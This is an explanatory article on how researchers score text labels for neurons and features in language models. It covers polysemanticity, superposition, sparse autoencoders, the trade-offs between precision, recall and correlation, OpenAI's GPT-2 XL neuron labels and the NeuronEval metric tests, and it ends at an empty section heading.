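# Scoring explanations of polysemantic neurons and distributed features

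## Neurons, features and what an explanation score measures

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. One common method is to pick a small part of a network, find the inputs that activate it, and write a short text describing them, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". This text is called an explanation, a label or a description. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open language model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. Networks have far too many parts for people to label by hand, so language models write most explanations. Researchers tell good explanations from bad ones using a score, which is a number for how well the text matches the part's behaviour.

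Neurons often respond to more than one thing, and concepts often have no neuron of their own. This makes explanations harder to score, because an explanation can score well while leaving out much of what the neuron does.

### How a neuron gets its label

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model receives a list of numbers and computes new ones. Part of that work happens in a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and the neurons sit inside this block. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the results with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

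a = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the incoming list, w holds the neuron's weights, b is the constant, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result a is the neuron's activation on that token. The activations of all the neurons in a layer on one token form an activation vector.

To label a neuron, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record the neuron's activation at every token. They then give the passages with the strongest activations to another language model, the explainer, and prompt it to describe in a phrase or a sentence what the passages have in common. According to Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, OpenAI used this procedure in 2023 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as the explainer, and many later projects adopted it. Their survey also notes that explainers tend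 towards generic summaries, and that a different prompt or explainer can produce a different label for the same neuron. The choice of passages can also affect the label, because passages about a concept that activates the neuron only moderately may never reach the explainer.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe the goal of a neuron's label as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. A good label should let a reader work out which inputs activate the neuron strongly and which do not. It need not describe how the neuron affects the model's output, which a separate family of explanations covers.

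### Many concepts in one neuron, one feature across many neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to one. Deciding whether concepts are unrelated takes some judgement. The label "string instruments" covers a neuron active on violins, cellos and harps, but no ordinary phrase covers one active on both court citations and cooking recipes. To call a neuron polysemantic, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that changing its activation affects the model's behaviour in connection with both concepts. Scores based only on inputs do not measure this effect.

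Some neurons may appear polysemantic because of the categories people use to interpret them. Nick Cammarata argued in 2026 that seemingly polysemantic neurons often detect one coherent pattern. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly define the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept in its own right, so a unit is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people have words for.

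*Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) reports that, among GPT-2 neurons that detect a particular word form, 67.3% did not distinguish between the word's senses and only 0.1% were selective for one sense. A neuron active on "bank" in passages about both rivers and money can seem to represent two concepts when it responds to one word. The label "the word bank" would cover both uses, while "financial institutions" would miss the activations in passages about rivers.

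The opposite mismatch is also common. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whichever units carry it. It is distributed when a pattern over many neurons carries it and no single neuron does. A longer label for one neuron would not solve this problem, because the feature to be described spans many neurons.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons, in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that together promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". They switched these neurons off on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The median was 4.99, a very large change. After "Diagnostic services play an", for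 instance, the most likely next word changed from "essential" to "crucial".

They then did the reverse, keeping the six neurons, plus four that are active on almost everything, and switching off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was only 0.053. Removing any one of the six on its own hardly changed the prediction, which suggests that their contributions are redundant. A label for one of them might therefore fit its activations well and still give a poor idea of the mechanism.

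Small groups of this kind accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts. On the remaining prompts, the computation may be spread over many more neurons, or the search may have failed to find the relevant groups.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons treated as one unit, or geometrically, an arrow in the space of activation vectors. A layer of m neurons has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. If the layer stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up traces of the others, an effect called interference.

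*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. Without the second condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify, even one from which no feature's value could be recovered.

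Their smallest example stores two features in one number. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let each be present independently with probability p. The network stores only the difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder can read a positive h as "feature one is present" and a negative h as "feature two is present". This works when either feature appears alone and when both are absent. It fails only when both are present, because h is then 0 and both seem absent. That happens with probability p². The share of each feature's variance that the decoder recovers is

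R² = 1 − p / (1 − p)

which is about 0.99 when p is 0.01. Rare features can therefore share space at very little cost. The decoder has to be nonlinear, though. The best linear readout of either feature never gets above 0.5, however rare the features are.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues observed this kind of sharing in small trained networks. As the features became rarer, the neurons shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic. In a network with ten features, each present on at most 4% of inputs, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and each neuron served several features.

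Polysemanticity can also occur without any superposition. Take two features and two neurons, so that there is room for both. If each feature has its own neuron, both neurons are monosemantic. Now rotate the two feature directions by 45 degrees. The neurons hold

n₁ = (f₁ − f₂) / √2 and n₂ = (f₁ + f₂) / √2

Each neuron now responds to both features, so each feature is spread across both neurons. The feature directions are still at right angles. Up to a constant factor, adding the two neurons gives exactly f₁, and subtracting n₁ from n₂ gives f₂. Because the features don't interfere with each other, Shi and colleagues do not count this as superposition, even though the neurons look polysemantic.

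The likelihood of such a rotation in a real network depends on where the features are. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Barez and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream, the shared channel through which layers pass information to each other, has no such step, so features there may lie in any direction. Polysemantic neurons can still arise in layers with a privileged basis, even when features do not outnumber neurons, as in a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that Barez and colleagues cite. Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. A score showing that a label misses half of a neuron's activity is evidence of polysemanticity, or just of a bad label, but not of superposition.

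### Four responses

Researchers have tried four main ways of producing explanations under these conditions:

- They give each neuron one label and report how well it fits.
- They give each neuron several labels, one for each group of inputs that activates it, as in *NeuronScope* (2026), which argues that a single static description masks mixed meanings.
- They learn a dictionary of new units from the network's activation vectors, and label these units in place of the neurons.
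- They look for a direction that corresponds to a concept and treat the projection onto it as one unit.

Dictionaries need a little more explanation. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the idea that features have their own directions, more numerous than the neurons, and try to find those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that rebuilds an activation vector h from a few entries of a large learned dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz. The list z says how strongly each entry is active, and most of its values are zero. Training minimises

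‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total size of the entries in use, and λ sets the balance between them. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and, like a neuron, has an activation on every input. A transcoder is a related kind of dictionary that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

A simpler method represents a concept as a direction φ in activation space. The projection φ · h then measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation vector h. One way to get φ is to subtract the average activation vector of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. The method assumes that a straight line through activation space models the concept well, which is true for some concepts but not others. In the two-features-in-one-number example, a linear readout scored at most 0.5 for features that could be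 recovered almost fully by other means. Barez and colleagues also note that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several representations of refusal in that model.

A dictionary also doesn't guarantee one latent per concept. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on image and text data and measured how well the latents matched known categories with the F1 score (defined below; 1 is a perfect match). For the tench, a kind of fish, the best single latent in one SAE scored 0.446. Requiring five latents to be active together raised the score to 0.768. With ordinary ReLU SAEs, 13 of 15 categories scored best with several latents. When the comparison also included Top-K SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents on each input, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single Top-K latent. Whether a feature looks distributed therefore depends partly on the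 choice of dictionary.

### Scoring a label on one neuron

The same scores work for neurons, latents and directions, because each yields one number per input. Oikarinen and colleagues show that most published evaluations compare a unit's activation on each input with a judgement of whether the label fits that input. These judgements can come from a labelled dataset, human raters or a language model. In simulation scoring, which OpenAI used for its GPT-2 XL labels, a language model instead predicts the activations from the label.

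A hypothetical neuron shows how the metrics differ. Suppose researchers test it on 10,000 passages and find it active on 100: all 60 passages with legal citations and all 40 with recipes. The label "legal citations" is accurate but omits the recipes. The label "text with numbers and abbreviations" is vague because it fits 1,000 passages, including all 100 on which the neuron is active.

| Metric | Definition | "Legal citations" | "Numbers and abbreviations" |
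|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the active passages that fit the label | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Precision | Share of the passages fitting the label on which the neuron is active | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Passages that are active and fit the label ÷ passages that are active or fit the label | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of inactive passages that do not fit the label | 0.80 | 0.95 |
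| AUC | Chance that a random active passage fits the label better than a random inactive one, with ties counting half | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Correlation | Covariance of the two lists ÷ the product of their standard deviations | 0.77 | 0.30 |

The vague label scores higher on recall, balanced accuracy and AUC, while "legal citations" scores higher on precision, F1, IoU, AUPRC and correlation.

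The scores disagree because the neuron is rarely active. The vague label wrongly fits 900 passages. Balanced accuracy divides these by the 9,900 inactive passages, and the resulting 9% error rate barely lowers the score. Precision divides the same 900 by the 1,000 passages that fit the label, which gives a 90% error rate. With a yes-or-no label, AUC equals balanced accuracy and has the same weakness. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all passages on which label and neuron agree, is even worse, since "Legal citations" gets 0.996 and a label that fits no passage gets 0.99.

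Precision has the opposite weakness, since it does not fall when a label omits one of the neuron's concepts. It gives "legal citations" a perfect 1, and would do the same for "recipes" or for a label that fits a single citation. A reversed version of AUC, which measures how well the neuron's activation picks out the passages that fit the label, behaves similarly and gives "legal citations" about 0.998. Some studies also treat the neuron as the predictor and the concept as the truth, which swaps recall and precision, so a reader comparing two papers needs to check which convention each one uses.

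F1, IoU, AUPRC and correlation penalise both kinds of error. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (IoU + 1). For correlation, the calculation for "legal citations" uses the 60 passages where both lists say yes, the 9,900 where both say no, and the totals for each list:

(60 × 9,900) / √(60 × 100 × 9,900 × 9,940) ≈ 0.77

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how 18 metrics respond to labels that are too narrow or too broad, and these four were among the five that passed. Only the label "legal citations or recipes" gets a perfect score on all four.

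A single number does not show what is wrong with a label. A label that fits 167 passages, including all 100 active ones, also has an F1 of about 0.75, but it is too broad and needs narrowing, while "legal citations" needs an addition. Reporting both recall and precision distinguishes the two cases.

The calculations so far treat the neuron as either on or off. Real activations vary in strength, and correlation gives more weight to strong ones. If the neuron's activation is 10 on every citation and 4 on every recipe, the correlation for "legal citations" rises from 0.77 to about 0.95, although the label omits as many passages as before. Metrics that need a yes or no depend on the threshold researchers choose for "active". A threshold at the top 1% of activations includes the recipes, while one at the top 0.6% excludes them and gives "legal citations" a perfect 1 on every metric in the table.

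The choice of test passages can have an equally large effect. In this version of the neuron, the 20 strongest activations are all citations. The half-right label "legal citations" fits all 20 passages, so it looks perfect. The vague label also fits them all, as would "text". An explainer that saw only these passages would have no reason to mention recipes, and a test on the same kind of passage would not reveal the omission.

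Many studies use top-and-random sampling, which adds random passages to the strongest ones. With 20 of each, the chance that the random half contains no recipe is about 92%, since only 4 passages in 1,000 are recipes. "Legal citations" would then still fit every active passage and no inactive one. This sampling also helps the vague label, which would wrongly fit about two of the 20 random passages. With activity counted as on or off, its correlation would be around 0.90, compared with 0.30 on the full set.

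Researchers take this shortcut because units are often active on very few inputs, and a language model or a person has to judge every passage in the test. A random sample of 1,000 passages would contain about ten on which this neuron is active, and only four of those would be recipes. A small test with many strong examples requires far fewer judgments, but it will usually contain no recipes, and then no metric can detect that the label omits them.

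## OpenAI's one-sentence labels for GPT-2 XL neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, ran a small test of this kind on every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote a short label for each of the 307,200 neurons and scored every label. Both models are now several generations old, but later projects copied the scoring method, so its details still matter.

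### Explaining, simulating and correlating

The procedure labels neurons in GPT-2 XL, the subject model. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which writes the labels, and the simulator, which tests them.

According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the researchers searched 50,000 texts for the strongest examples and kept the top 20. The explainer's prompt shows excerpts from these texts token by token, with the neuron's activation beside each token. The prompt contains five excerpts of 64 tokens each, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). For neurons active on fewer than 20% of tokens, the prompt lists only the tokens with non-zero activations, which avoids long runs of zeros.

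The simulator receives the label and some new text, but not the neuron's activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

One GPT-2 XL neuron responds to words for movement with the feet, such as "ran", "kicked" and "tiptoed", as Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, recount. With invented numbers, a test of that label on one short sentence might look like this:

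| | He | kicked | the | ball | and | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The correlation is 0.96. The predictions are too high throughout, but correlation ignores scale, so the only real mistake is the 3 on "ball". Suppose the neuron also responds to baking ingredients, which the label omits. We add a second sentence to the test, "Add the flour and stir gently", where the true activation is 7 on "flour" and 0 elsewhere, and the simulator predicts 0 throughout. The correlation over all twelve tokens drops to 0.74, whereas it would have stayed at 0.96 without the second sentence.

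Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which measures whether the predicted activations can stand in for the real ones inside the model. The researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated values and measure how far the model's next-word probabilities move. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation in place of the simulated values:

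ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

Each D is an average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, in this case the outputs of the altered and unaltered models. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than a constant. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so the project mostly relied on correlation, which it found tracked the ablation score reasonably well. The researchers also checked that people preferred higher-scoring labels, because a label could help one copy of GPT-4 predict activations while meaning little to a human reader.

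### How the labels scored

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, which has the same title as the paper, that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. Scores were lower in later layers, and Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fell sharply when the researchers tried larger subject models.

Few labels scored highly. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had a label that captured more than half of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation above about 0.71. OpenAI reports more than 1,000 neurons with scores of 0.8 or higher and concedes that most of them "are not very interesting".

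The published scores come from a favourable test, which used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Scores were lower on random text alone. Atkinson and Feucht say the sample was mixed because activations are rare and because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation. The researchers wanted to know how well the method would work if polysemanticity were already solved, and the strongest excerpts come closer to that condition because they often share one concept.

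According to OpenAI, a label that scores 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is only part of what the neuron does. A label can reach that score by describing the strongest concept and omitting the weaker ones, as with the invented neuron for citations and recipes. Top-and-random sampling also favours vague labels.

Low scores are also ambiguous and do not prove that a neuron is polysemantic. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept for which people have no word, and that no short explanation would fit in either case. Some low scores were also due to poor labels from GPT-4. Human-written labels scored higher than GPT-4's, and scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

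### Searching for directions that score better

If neurons are the wrong units, some directions in the same layer may be easier to describe. Leo Gao, one of the paper's authors, devised a search for them. It starts from a random direction v, whose activation is the projection v · h. GPT-4 explains this direction and simulates its activations, just as it would for a neuron. The search then holds the simulated activations s fixed and adjusts v to raise the correlation between v · h and s. GPT-4 explains the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats.

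In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Only about 1.5% of all neurons in the model scored higher than 0.718.

The mathematics of the adjustment step shows what kind of result this is. With s fixed, the direction with the highest correlation is

v ∝ C⁻¹c

where C is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors and c lists each neuron's covariance with s. Ordinary linear regression gives the same answer when it predicts s from h. In other words, GPT-4 proposes a description, and the search looks for the weighted combination of neurons that best matches what GPT-4 expects of it.

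A neuron's score is informative about the network because nobody chose the neuron for its score. An optimised direction scores high by construction, much as a regression line fits the data used to draw it. If the direction has more entries than there are tokens, the fit could even be perfect by chance, so the score is only meaningful on new text. Even then, 0.718 shows only that the layer contains some directions GPT-4 can describe, not how much of the layer's activity they cover or whether GPT-2 XL uses them. The search also favours directions that score well because of flaws in the scoring method, so if vague labels can score well, it may return a direction with a vague label.

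### One unit, several datasets

Two years earlier, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google had found that even random directions can look meaningful. Their paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), studied BERT, an older language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences with the highest values for it.

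In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and recounted an event, such as Everton's talks over a new stadium. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a bag or pocket. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and labeled the neuron confidently.

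The full experiment covered 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern 80% of the time for 25 randomly chosen neurons, 82% of the time for random directions, and 14% of the time for random sets of sentences. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

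Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region for each dataset. Nearby sentences also tend to be similar, so the top ten for a direction will often share a topic even if the direction doesn't represent it. Finally, annotators differ in how readily they see patterns, with one finding an average of 1.6 per direction and another 0.56.

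They did find some directions with a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, far more than chance would produce, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five bands from lowest to highest activation in all four datasets. But looking at the top ten sentences was a poor way to find such directions.

The results do not apply directly to GPT-2 XL's neurons. BERT's "neurons" are entries of an output vector, which lacks the kind of privileged basis found in an MLP. OpenAI's texts also came from GPT-2's training data, which is much more varied than Quora questions. But both methods look at top examples, and a simulation score would not have exposed the problem. A label such as "questions about songs" could predict neuron 221's activations well on new Quora questions and fail on Wikipedia. OpenAI warned in its announcement that even high-scoring labels "could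 do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts" because they only describe a correlation.

### Errors in the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-2 XL labels on 300 neurons drawn at random from the about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. The test therefore covered only the labels that GPT-4 had rated highest.

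The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the neuron's label and wrote a sentence containing each one, to test whether the neuron is active where the label predicts. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fits the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

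Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. On average, a neuron was inactive on about a third of the text that fitted its label, and half of the text that activated it did not fit. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels carried information about the neurons.

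Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, so a label that scored 0.95 was no more reliable than one that scored 0.8. The score may still be useful across all 307,200 neurons, because these 300 all scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

The recall figure depends on Huang and colleagues' decision to count any activation above zero, whereas simulation scoring gives more weight to strong activations. Some of the missing half may be faint activity that a reader would not care about, but some may come from the neuron's other concepts, which often activate it less strongly than its main one. A single F1 score cannot distinguish these two cases.

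Huang and colleagues also show how a wrong label can get a perfect simulation score. Take a neuron active only on "2000", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but the simulator can only go wrong if "2001" appears in the test. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

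so the error would go unnoticed about 199 times in 200. Their own test avoids this by sampling directly from the text that fits the label.

They also tested whether several neurons with similar labels do better together than alone. They used a linear probe, which is a fitted weighted sum, to predict from the activations of up to 16 neurons whether a sentence fits the label.

| F1 | One neuron, no probe | One neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
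|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with the most similar labels | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Random neurons | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Choosing 16 neurons by label is barely better than choosing 16 at random. One explanation is that the information is distributed, so almost any handful of neurons carries some of it. Some caution is needed in reading the F1 scores, however, because a probe that always answers yes gets 0.67 if half the test sentences fit the label.

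### Swapping activations to test for causal effect

A neuron can be active on years without the model using it to handle them. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers reran that prompt but replaced the neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to 2001.

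They applied the test to groups of neurons whose labels mention numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations, which make up 27% of all labels. The tasks included converting units, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task they intervened on the top-ranked neurons in a layer, ranking them by GPT-4's labels and their scores, by the correlation between a neuron's activation and the relevant words, or at random.

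Ranking neurons by label had about as much effect as ordering them randomly, except for numbers, where it had more effect but still far less than ranking by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so some neurons mattered, but the labels did not identify them. The comparison somewhat favors the correlation ranking, because that ranking used activations on the test inputs themselves.

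Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's answer in any task, and a better label would not have changed that. The effect may appear only when the researcher intervenes on a group of neurons, as with the six neurons behind "an" in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Can one sentence cover several concepts?

A general argument against single labels is that one sentence about a polysemantic neuron has to be either incomplete, which lowers recall, or vague, which lowers precision. The labels "legal citations" and "text with numbers and abbreviations" illustrate this problem.

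Many of the GPT-2 XL labels are vague. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of them. Another common form is a general category followed by "specifically" and a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. The scoring did little to discourage vague labels. Gao noticed a neuron active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a label covering every "stop" scored highly for it. Five random excerpts will seldom contain a "stop" without "don't" or "can't" before it, which is the case that would show the label is too broad.

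A one-sentence label can use "or" to cover unrelated patterns without being incomplete or vague, as in "legal citations or recipes". People write such labels when they notice the need. On Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled units, a user's label for a neuron in GPT-2 Small covers sports scores, the phrase "is a" and the names of sports teams, while GPT-4's label covers only sports numbers. Newer explainers sometimes write such labels too. For another neuron in that model, GPT-4 gave "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5 named an NBA player and, separately, strings of repeated numerals. The site shows no scores for any of these labels, so it isn't clear whether the longer ones fit better.

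A one-sentence label can join several concepts with "or", but the explainer has to see the second concept before it can add it, and the strongest five excerpts may all show the first. Labels could already use "or" in 2023. One of the 300 that Huang and colleagues tested was "verbs related to movement or running out of something", yet its neuron was also active in a sentence about ice cream. Lists are also hard to score. A long enough list fits any neuron, so a fair comparison has to take length into account, and one score for the whole list does not show which items are wrong.

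### Where single labels are still in use

Researchers now mostly apply single labels to dictionary latents instead of neurons, hoping that latents are closer to monosemantic. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives each latent one written interpretation. *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses one-sentence explanations for latents in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Neuronpedia still applies OpenAI's explanation format to latents, and its label "occurrences of the name 'Neil'" is nearly complete if the latent really is that specific.

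Neurons still get short labels when a researcher has to read many labels at once. *ADAG* (2026) automates the description of attribution graphs, maps of how parts of a model contribute to a particular output. One of its prompts calls for the shortest possible description of the text a neuron promotes or suppresses. A label that only has to hold for a particular set of input prompts can omit what the neuron does elsewhere.

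Simulation scoring is also still used. *NeuronScope* applies it to neurons, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applies it to latents, with Google's Gemini Flash predicting activations from 0 to 10. Latents can make the sampling problem worse, because many are active even less often than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that 30% of the latents in one dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B were active no more than 200 times in ten million tokens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, warns that random counterexamples provide little information about precision, and that recall is a less adequate guide for sparser, more specific units.

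## NeuronEval's tests of which metrics notice a missing concept

Huang and colleagues retested GPT-2 XL neuron labels that had scored at least 0.8 by correlation and found an average F1 of only 0.56. Two scores can disagree this much because they respond to different mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues damaged correct labels in controlled ways and checked which of 18 metrics gave the damaged versions a lower score. One kind of damage, removing half of what a label covers, resembles leaving out one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts.

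### An evaluation as two lists

The framework behind the tests, NeuronEval, reduces an evaluation to two lists with one entry per input. The list a holds the unit's activations. The list c records whether the label fits each input, either as 1 or 0 or as a number in between, such as the share of human raters who say it fits. A score is then some function s(a, c). The paper's own example is a neuron active only on pets:

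| | Dog | Cat | Dog | Bear | Monkey | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c for "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c for "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Dog" has perfect precision and a recall of 0.67. "Animal" has perfect recall and a precision of 0.5. Only "pet" gets 1 on both.

Nineteen earlier evaluations fit this scheme. They differ in the metric, the source of c, the dataset, and whether an input is a token, a pixel, or a whole text or image. Writing them in the same form shows, for example, that many human studies measure recall. Raters in these studies see only a neuron's strongest examples and say whether the label fits, so the value of c on other inputs doesn't affect the score.

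### Damaging a correct label

The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 in c to 0 with probability one half. The Extra Labels Test keeps every 1 and turns randomly chosen 0s into 1s, so that the label covers about twice as many inputs as before. The activations stay the same in both tests, so a useful metric should fall:

Δs = s(a, damaged c) − s(a, correct c)

NeuronEval rescales every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counts a fall only if it exceeds 0.001. A metric passes if it falls for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones.

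The real units come from eight settings. Four use neurons in image classifiers, two with output neurons and two with neurons from a late hidden layer. Two use detectors for 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour. The last two use output neurons of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, where each neuron predicts one common token. The network's design determines the correct label for each output neuron. Hidden neurons have no known correct label, so the researchers used the image category with the highest IoU. None of the settings includes hidden neurons in a language model, the kind of unit OpenAI labelled.

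The simulated units match a concept exactly. The share of inputs containing the concept ranges from about half to one in 10,000. For 11 of the 18 metrics, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, simulated | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | Yes |
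| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | No |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60 | No |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 60 | 100 | 100 | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 60 | 99.3 | 100 | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | No |

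Recall cannot fall in the Extra Labels Test, because extending a label to more inputs never removes an active input it already covered. Removing half the labels at random leaves precision the same on average, so on real units precision falls about as often as it rises.

AUC and inverse AUC (the reversed version, in which the activation predicts the label) do respond to the damage, but only slightly when a unit is rarely active. For a simulated unit active on a share γ of inputs, doubling the label lowers AUC by

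γ / (2(1 − γ))

which is 0.06 when γ is 0.1 and 0.0005 when γ is 0.001. Halving the label lowers inverse AUC by γ / (2(2 − γ)), or about 0.00025 for the rarer unit. Mean activation difference, the average activation on inputs that fit the label minus the average on the rest, has the same weakness. It falls from 1 to 0.9995 for that unit, because the active inputs that have lost their label are mixed in with about 2,000 times as many inactive ones. Dictionary latents are especially exposed to this problem, since their training encourages them to be active rarely.

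Each metric passes or fails on its average over the eight settings, so one that passes can still fail in some of them. On the output neurons of a network that classifies scenes, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of units in the Missing Labels Test. The threshold for "active" is a likely reason. If the researcher counts only the very strongest activations as active, and these are far fewer than the inputs that fit the label, then removing the label from half of those inputs halves both the hits and the false alarms, and F1 hardly changes. Correlation needs no threshold and fell for 99% of the same units.

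### Why top-and-random sampling changes the result

Correlation passes both tests on the full dataset and fails on a top-and-random sample. The researchers' version used 50 inputs per unit, 25 from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. In the Extra Labels Test, all the wrongly labelled inputs are ones on which a simulated unit is inactive, so they can enter the sample almost only through its random half. The chance that at least one does is

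1 − (1 − γ)²⁵

This calculation gives 93% for a unit active on a tenth of inputs, 22% for one active on a hundredth, and 2.5% for one active on a thousandth. The simulated scores fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of cases, so the calculation accounts for nearly the whole result.

The average of 60% on real units is inflated by the two bird settings, where every attribute appears on at least 5% of images and the score fell for about 94% of units. In the other six settings, it fell for between 45% and 51% of units, about the rate expected by chance. Oikarinen and colleagues say this bias is why the GPT-2 XL labels could have such high correlations but such modest F1 scores.

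### Units whose function is known

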